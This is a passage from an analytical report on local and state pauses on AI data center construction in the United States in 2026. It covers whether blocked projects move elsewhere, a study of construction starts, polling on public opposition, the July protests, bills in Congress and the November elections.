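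It is unclear whether any of these four developers has found another site. The housing plan in Atlanta makes a data center on that land unlikely, but the companies that would have rented space there still need computers somewhere. Before it left Aurora, Vantage said it was looking for another site.

Long suspensions are especially hard to classify. Miklian cites research on a Google data center in Luxembourg that stayed suspended for years while the company kept its options open. Until Google builds the data center or abandons the project, nobody can say whether that capacity has been delayed, displaced or prevented.

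### What makes a site easy to replace

A developer can replace a site more easily if no utility has promised it power yet. A promise to deliver 300 MW to one substation usually can't be transferred to a site served by another, so moving requires a new study and a new place in the queue, which can take years. A developer without such a promise loses little by leaving, apart from the money spent on land options and designs.

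Fiber-optic cable is easier to obtain than power, because a company can extend a line to a rural site if the project is large enough to cover the cost. Land outside the big cities is even easier to obtain, because many counties have the kind of large, fairly flat site that a hyperscale campus needs.

Tax terms probably matter less than developers suggest. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* says large data centers seldom pass the "but-for" test, which a project passes only if it would have gone elsewhere without the subsidy. Brookings similarly found that state incentives are tiny compared with what hyperscale developers spend on construction. The association still sees a dilemma for planners, because if a community refuses a project, the developer may choose a neighboring jurisdiction and the community may suffer some of the effects anyway.

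How close a data center must be to its users depends on what it does. A signal takes about 16 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles through fiber and back. This delay hardly matters for AI training, which can run for weeks, but it matters more for financial trading or online games. Cloud companies also build data centers within a few dozen miles of each other so that one can take over quickly if another fails. A pause is therefore more likely to move an AI training campus elsewhere than an addition to an existing cloud cluster.

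Northern Virginia has the best-known cluster of data centers. Cornfield (2026) reported in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* that the county's supervisors voted in November 2026 to delay approvals for data centers and electrical substations for 12 months. The county had earlier doubted whether a blanket moratorium would be legal, so the pause may work by postponing decisions the board already controls, such as special exceptions. Its length matches the time state law allows for a rezoning.

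Loudoun's pause could show how easily developers can replace the most valuable sites, but they were already building more elsewhere. Atlanta passed Northern Virginia in data center construction in the first half of 2026, before the vote, according to *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on a market report by the real estate company CBRE. A further shift toward Atlanta in 2027 would therefore not prove that Loudoun's pause caused the shift.

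Eastern Oregon also has advantages that Amazon, which began building there 15 years ago, would find hard to copy quickly elsewhere. In September, David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County commission, told OPB that the state could do what it liked with its own land but should leave private property to the counties. Local officials expected the projects planned near Boardman to continue. Jim Doherty, a former commissioner who supports tighter rules, disagreed about the industry's prospects, saying "the honeymoon is over."

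The officials' forecast looked much less plausible after Kotek's October halt on pollution permits. Amazon may still prefer to wait until July 2027, because it already has data centers, staff and power lines in the area. In that case the pause would delay construction but move little of it elsewhere.

### Whether the next county stays open

A project can also move only if another place will accept it. In June 2026, Coachella, Indio, the city of Imperial and Imperial County, all in the California desert, paused data centers within about two weeks of each other, and Desert Hot Springs soon followed, according to KESQ's *Desert Hot Springs hits pause on data centers*. Coachella also ended its agreement with the developer of a proposed technology campus. A company that wanted to build in that part of the desert would have had to look well beyond the next town.

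Miklian tested whether restrictions spread in this way. In a typical month, about one county in 900 adopted its first restriction. In the three months after a neighboring county with the same opposition group had adopted one, the monthly rate was five in 54, or about 9%, but this rests on only five adoptions. After allowing for other differences, Miklian estimated an increase of 5.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 12.7). Restrictions may well spread between neighbors, but this test doesn't establish the strong effect the paper describes.

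If pauses do spread to nearby places, one pause could prevent construction beyond its own territory. It could also send developers to places with less organized opposition. That would fit Tilton's finding that rural areas have most of the planned data centers but only a quarter of the restrictions.

### Whether fewer projects have started construction

Miklian also examined 898 projects with a known announcement month. For 110 of them, a government in the same county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of those 110 projects (16%) and 370 of the other 788 (47%).

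Timing explains much of that gap. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to start. After Miklian adjusted for announcement month and reported size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to about 8. That is about nine fewer starts among the 110 projects, but the 95% interval runs from 18 fewer to two more, so the true effect could be zero.

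The order of events also weakens the case that the restrictions stopped projects. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came before the cancellation in eight cases, after it in ten, and in the same month in six, so at most 14 of the cancellations could have been a response to a restriction already in force.

Construction was more common where residents had organized before the vote, the opposite of what Miklian had expected. Developers had started building 17 of 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, and only one of 39 in counties without it. One explanation is that a permit application gives residents something specific to fight, but pauses often exempt projects that have already applied. In March 2026, for example, the city council in Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 MW or more but let two projects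 already in permitting continue.

Another possibility is that the 39 projects were at an earlier stage or more speculative, so residents had not heard of them and developers had less reason to start. The group is small enough that a few projects could change the result.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it matches projects and restrictions by county. A city's pause does not apply outside the city limits, yet the study treats every project in that county as affected. It also includes a Nebius project in Independence, Missouri, that the city's pause expressly exempts. Such errors would tend to hide any effect that pauses have on the projects they cover. The adjusted figures do not yet establish the conclusion of *Data Center Constructions in the United States* that early restrictions are the most likely to halt construction, though it may be true.

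Even a clear drop in construction would not show whether projects were abandoned or moved, because Miklian's data can't separate the two. No published study appears to have measured displacement directly. The Brookings study of local jobs included canceled projects but did not track whether their developers moved to other sites. Measuring displacement properly would require tracking each developer's later proposals, and ideally the customer's too, because a cloud company that loses one site may rent space from a different developer.

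Company filings show that at least some executives take pauses seriously. In its October 2025 quarterly report, Microsoft listed community opposition and local moratoriums among the risks to its operations. Companies disclose many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how much capacity Microsoft expects to lose.

Delay is one reason the risk matters even if every project eventually goes ahead. In CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, an industry source said that a moratorium "might as well be a ban" for companies racing to open. That exaggerates the effect of a 45-day pause, but it is closer to the truth for a one-year pause on a building that takes 12 to 18 months to construct, especially if the customer can sign with a competitor.

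### Power and equipment shortages

Many data centers were running late before most of the pauses began. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the projects due that year would be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Developers planned to finish 140 projects totaling 16,000 MW. Up to 11,000 MW of the capacity due that year still showed no sign of construction (Axios, 2026, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*). These figures are worldwide, and Sightline attributed the delays to limited power and scarce grid equipment as well as community opposition. In July the high estimate was still half (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*).

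Demand has stayed strong despite these problems. Vincent reported record construction in the main US markets in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of data center space vacant. In the same six months, developers worldwide proposed 84 data centers of more than 100 MW each, still a historically high number, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026). The largest US technology companies planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on data centers, according to Fortune (2026).

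Data Center Watch's totals for the first half of 2026 add up to $198 billion, or 27% of that spending. The comparison makes the disruption look larger than it is, because a project's announced value covers several years of construction and many of the projects are only delayed. Still, opposition seems to affect more than a trivial share of what the industry wants to build.

These shortages also make displacement harder to see. Suppose manufacturers can supply transformers for ten large data centers in a year and developers want to build 15. If a county blocks one of the ten, its transformers can go to a waiting project, perhaps in another state and owned by another company. The country still gets ten data centers that year, even though the blocked developer never moved. Pauses would reduce the national total only if they left too few approved sites to use the available power and equipment.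 Construction was at a record high and local approvals had become a constraint alongside power and fiber, so the industry was probably closer to that point in late 2026 than a year earlier, but it had not clearly reached it.

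## What commentators make of the backlash

In March 2025, 51% of American voters supported building data centers in their area and 26% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By April 2026, about a quarter supported it and 65% opposed it. Commentators have attributed the change to a dispute over land and utility bills, anger at secret deals, distrust of technology companies, or opposition to AI itself. The polls fit the first explanation best, although people object to environmental effects at least as much as to higher bills.

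### How many people oppose a local data center

Gallup first polled on the subject from March 2 to 18, 2026, in a regular phone survey that usually reaches about 1,000 adults. It asked whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 48% were strongly opposed, 23% somewhat opposed, 20% somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, a figure that has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

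In Gallup (2026), 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were opposed. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was wider for strong opposition (56% and 39%). Opposition was highest in the Midwest and the South, where Bommarito found most of the pauses that spring.

In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 61% opposed new data centers in their area, 14% supported them and 25% did neither, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Gallup's figure for opposition was higher three months earlier, probably because it offered no middle answer. Annenberg's own surveys, which make change easier to judge because they repeat the same question, show that opposition rose 12 points in four months.

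Majorities of both parties oppose local data centers, and reporters often describe the issue as one that unites the parties. But Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that opinion had become more polarized as well as more negative.

Opposing a nearby data center is also different from supporting a moratorium. The closest national poll question, from a July AP-NORC survey of 3,424 adults, was about limiting the number of new data centers, which could be much less strict than a moratorium. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that about six in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported such a limit.

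### Land, the environment and utility bills

The Pew Research Center asked about specific effects of data centers in January and again in a survey of 10,548 adults that ended in August. The table shows the percentage who called each effect "mostly bad" (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

| Effect | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
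| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Some pollsters see electricity as the main concern. Mike Greenfield, who runs the polling firm Embold Research, said the opposition was "mostly about energy costs," according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported that electricity concerns outranked noise and environmental damage in another poll.

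Gallup's results suggest that Greenfield goes too far. Among people worried about the supply and cost of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who were not worried. Among people worried about the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of those who were not worried, a gap more than three times as large.

In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five gave quality-of-life reasons, such as traffic or a better use for the land. A similar share named economic costs such as higher utility bills, and 16% named pollution, including noise. Some people who said "energy" may have meant their bills, so concerns about energy use and about costs are hard to separate.

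Relatively few people in Pew's survey thought data centers were bad for jobs or tax revenue, so developers who promise critics more of both may be addressing a complaint that most opponents don't have.

### Secret deals and distrust of technology companies

None of these polls asked directly about secrecy, and Gallup's summary of people's reasons does not mention it. The evidence about its role comes from individual disputes, such as those over Amazon's nondisclosure agreements in eastern Oregon and the Monterey Park project that residents discovered by word of mouth. Secrecy may do more to explain why people organize than why they dislike data centers. Residents who learn about a project late have less time to influence it and more reason to suspect the officials who knew.

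Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that concerns escalate when companies and governments publish little reliable information. In Memphis, a community group began taking its own measurements of pollution around xAI's data center, and the NAACP sued the company.

Brookings also suggests that people treat data centers as a physical stand-in for technology companies they have stopped trusting. Lansing (2026), a commentator on the left, hoped in *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* that the November elections would bring a "widespread rejection of big tech's unchecked entitlement."

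Two polls give no sign that naming the companies behind data centers makes much difference to support. If distrust of those companies were the main cause of the backlash, naming them should reduce it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June asked about a local data center for AI projects by firms such as Meta, Amazon and xAI, and 14% were in favor. Annenberg also found 14% support at about the same time, when it asked about new data centers in general. This is only a rough test, because the polls differed in other ways. The limits Ohio voters approved in November also point to other causes, since many apply to data centers above a certain size, whoever owns them.

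### Opposition to AI itself

Gallup found that most of the remaining reasons opponents gave were concerns about AI. Young people may feel these concerns more strongly. In the poll E&E News described, 30% of respondents aged 18 to 24 named job losses as a top concern, ahead of electricity. In Annenberg's survey, 70% of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older.

Dislike of AI is a poor explanation for the rise in opposition. While opposition to local data centers grew by 12 points, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, at 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer. Heavy AI users were much less likely to expect harm than people who never use AI (29% compared with 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% compared with 64%).

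Change Research wrote two versions of its questions, one that mentioned AI and one that didn't. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55% with the mention and 51% without it. Opposition to local data centers hardly differed between the two versions.

These findings don't entirely rule out AI as a reason for the backlash. Annenberg's summary compares users with nonusers but does not report whether people who expect harm from AI are more likely to oppose a local data center. Someone who has disliked AI for years may also have realized only recently that they could act on that dislike through a council vote.

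### The protests of July 18

On July 18, 2026, opponents held what Reuters called the first coordinated national protests against data centers. *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reports that organizers had planned events in at least 125 places, including 16 in Texas and 11 in Georgia. These counts of planned events give little indication of turnout. Virginia Heffernan saw dozens of people in the rain at a rally in Kenilworth, New Jersey, as she wrote in The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*.

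HumansFirst, which Heffernan describes as a right-wing nonprofit, was behind the protests. Its co-founder Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party, compared the backlash to that conservative movement, which emerged in 2009, but called the anger over data centers nonpartisan. Ivan DelSol, a left-leaning activist, helped lead a protest in Imperial County, California, a desert area where a proposed project could take 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River.

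Kremer and some other organizers said they did not support moratoriums like New York's. Their demands included an open approval process, protection for water and health, well-paid union jobs and a way to hold developers to their promises. The protests are therefore good evidence of broad dissatisfaction but weaker evidence that people want construction to stop.

### The case for a pause and the case against

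Brookings accepts that a pause can give a community time, but argues that time alone solves little. Companies keep much of their project data private, so outside estimates of the effects vary widely, and will still vary after the pause unless someone collects better information. Brookings wants disclosure rules, community benefit agreements (contracts in which a developer makes specific promises to people nearby) and enforceable protection for electricity customers.

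Supporters of pauses can answer that oversight rules take time to write, and developers can keep applying in the meantime. Charlotte paused first and then commissioned research, while San Antonio began revising its development code without a pause, which left developers free to apply under the old rules. The two positions are compatible as long as a council uses its pause to do the work Brookings describes.

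Campaigners for longer or national pauses argue, with good reason, that a local pause may only send a project to the next county, which a national pause would prevent. Critics of a national pause reply that developers could build in other countries, and members of both parties worry about falling behind China. A national pause would also stop projects in places that want them.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on data centers until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support. Officials in Umatilla, Oregon, likewise argue that a state should not refuse investment on a town's behalf. But a town that hosts a data center collects the tax revenue, while people far outside it share the effects on power prices and sometimes on rivers.

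Developers say moratoriums will cost communities money. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's lobbying group, warned after the elections of "real world consequences," including the loss of tax revenue and of payments from technology companies, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Building trades unions make the stronger version of this argument, because their members need new projects when the current ones end, although a short pause mostly delays that work.

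OpenAI responded to the elections by publishing new commitments to the communities where it builds and asking lawmakers for "clear rules." The commitments may help in some places, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise. Brookings makes the same objection to companies' pledges to cover their own power costs.

President Trump has defended data centers more strongly than almost any other leading politician. In a post on August 31, he called them a "Golden Goose" and said communities that reject them would "end up being backwards and poor," according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026). Brookings found 100 to 200 data processing jobs in a typical host county, which does not support his claim that refusing a data center makes a place poor. The administration's better argument is national security, since training advanced AI in the United States requires computing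 power there, but that doesn't settle which town should host a data center or who should pay for the power lines.

### Proposals in Congress

The table lists the main federal proposals. The Ratepayer Protection Act is a different bill from the North Carolina one of the same name.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Pause large AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | Introduced, with little support |
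| Ratepayer Protection Act | Make state regulators consider charging data centers for the electricity costs they cause | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate in September |
| Senator Katie Britt's proposal | Turn the voluntary data center pledge Trump backs into law | Proposed in September |
| Senator Tom Cotton's bill | Loosen federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power | Proposed |
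| San Diego Democrats' bill | Require local consent for the Navy site | Announced in October |

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill covers AI data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale. An older data center of the same size with ordinary servers and air cooling might not be covered. The bill New York's legislature passed in June also used 20 MW, but Brookings reports that the governor's executive order, which began the state's pause, set the threshold at 50 MW.

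*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported on July 1 that a moratorium was not on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's agenda. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, has since called for a national moratorium. The Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, was still firmly opposed on November 18, according to *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026).

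Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Pallone is likely to replace Guthrie as chair in January 2027. That could lead to a hearing on a national pause and perhaps a committee vote. A pause probably won't become law while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and many Democrats also oppose the idea.

Even a mild bill on electricity costs stalled in the Senate. The House had passed the Ratepayer Protection Act overwhelmingly, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). On September 17, Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich blocked a quick vote and offered an alternative, saying the bill did not go far enough, CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026) reported. Democrats blocked the bill again on September 30, calling it little more than political messaging,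 according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). Its Senate sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was then in a close race. The Democrats had a point about the bill's substance, because under the bill state regulators could have considered the charges and declined to impose them.

None of these bills would override a local pause. Congress set a precedent for doing so with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lets local governments decide where cell towers go but bars them from prohibiting wireless service. A similar law for data centers might allow noise limits and setbacks but forbid moratoriums. Christian Britschgi of Reason, a libertarian magazine, thinks states are unlikely to override local pauses because data centers are so unpopular. Britschgi sees federalism as the industry's hope because it leaves developers free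 to build in places that still want them.

### What the November elections showed

Candidates and groups spent more than $380 million on television campaign ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on those ads by more than three to one. Democrats then took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Data Center Watch examined 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

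The count of 32 is weak evidence that the issue won elections, because it does not show how many losing candidates held the same view. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. When both candidates promise to be tough on data centers, the winner will have made that promise no matter what decided the race.

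Data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats did well nearly everywhere. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, welcomed the results but acknowledged that a single issue rarely decides statewide and national races. Other sympathetic accounts were less careful, such as *Elections Across U.S. Are Clear Rebuke of Unchecked AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Food & Water Action that treated the elections as a verdict on the industry. The local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think because people voted directly on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of the 41 measures.

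Ruddock writes that the industry's political spending achieved little. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, belongs to a network that spent millions of dollars on races nationwide. Lansing notes, however, that some candidates with funding from Anthropic won, including Scott Wiener in San Francisco.

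The election results could change policy in several states in 2027. Governors-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine have called for statewide pauses. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged the outgoing governor to halt data centers until the legislature could meet. A statewide pause would cover the rural counties that have most of the planned projects but few of the local restrictions.

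Georgia's Public Service Commission election may matter sooner. Democrats kept the two seats they had gained in 2025 and won a third, giving them control of the five-member commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, so it can decide how much of the cost of serving data centers households pay.

Whether the winners will pursue moratoriums is less certain. Two days after the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that he was discussing disclosure of water and energy use, a community support requirement, and protection from higher bills. These measures are close to what Brookings recommends, and a governor could pursue them without stopping construction.
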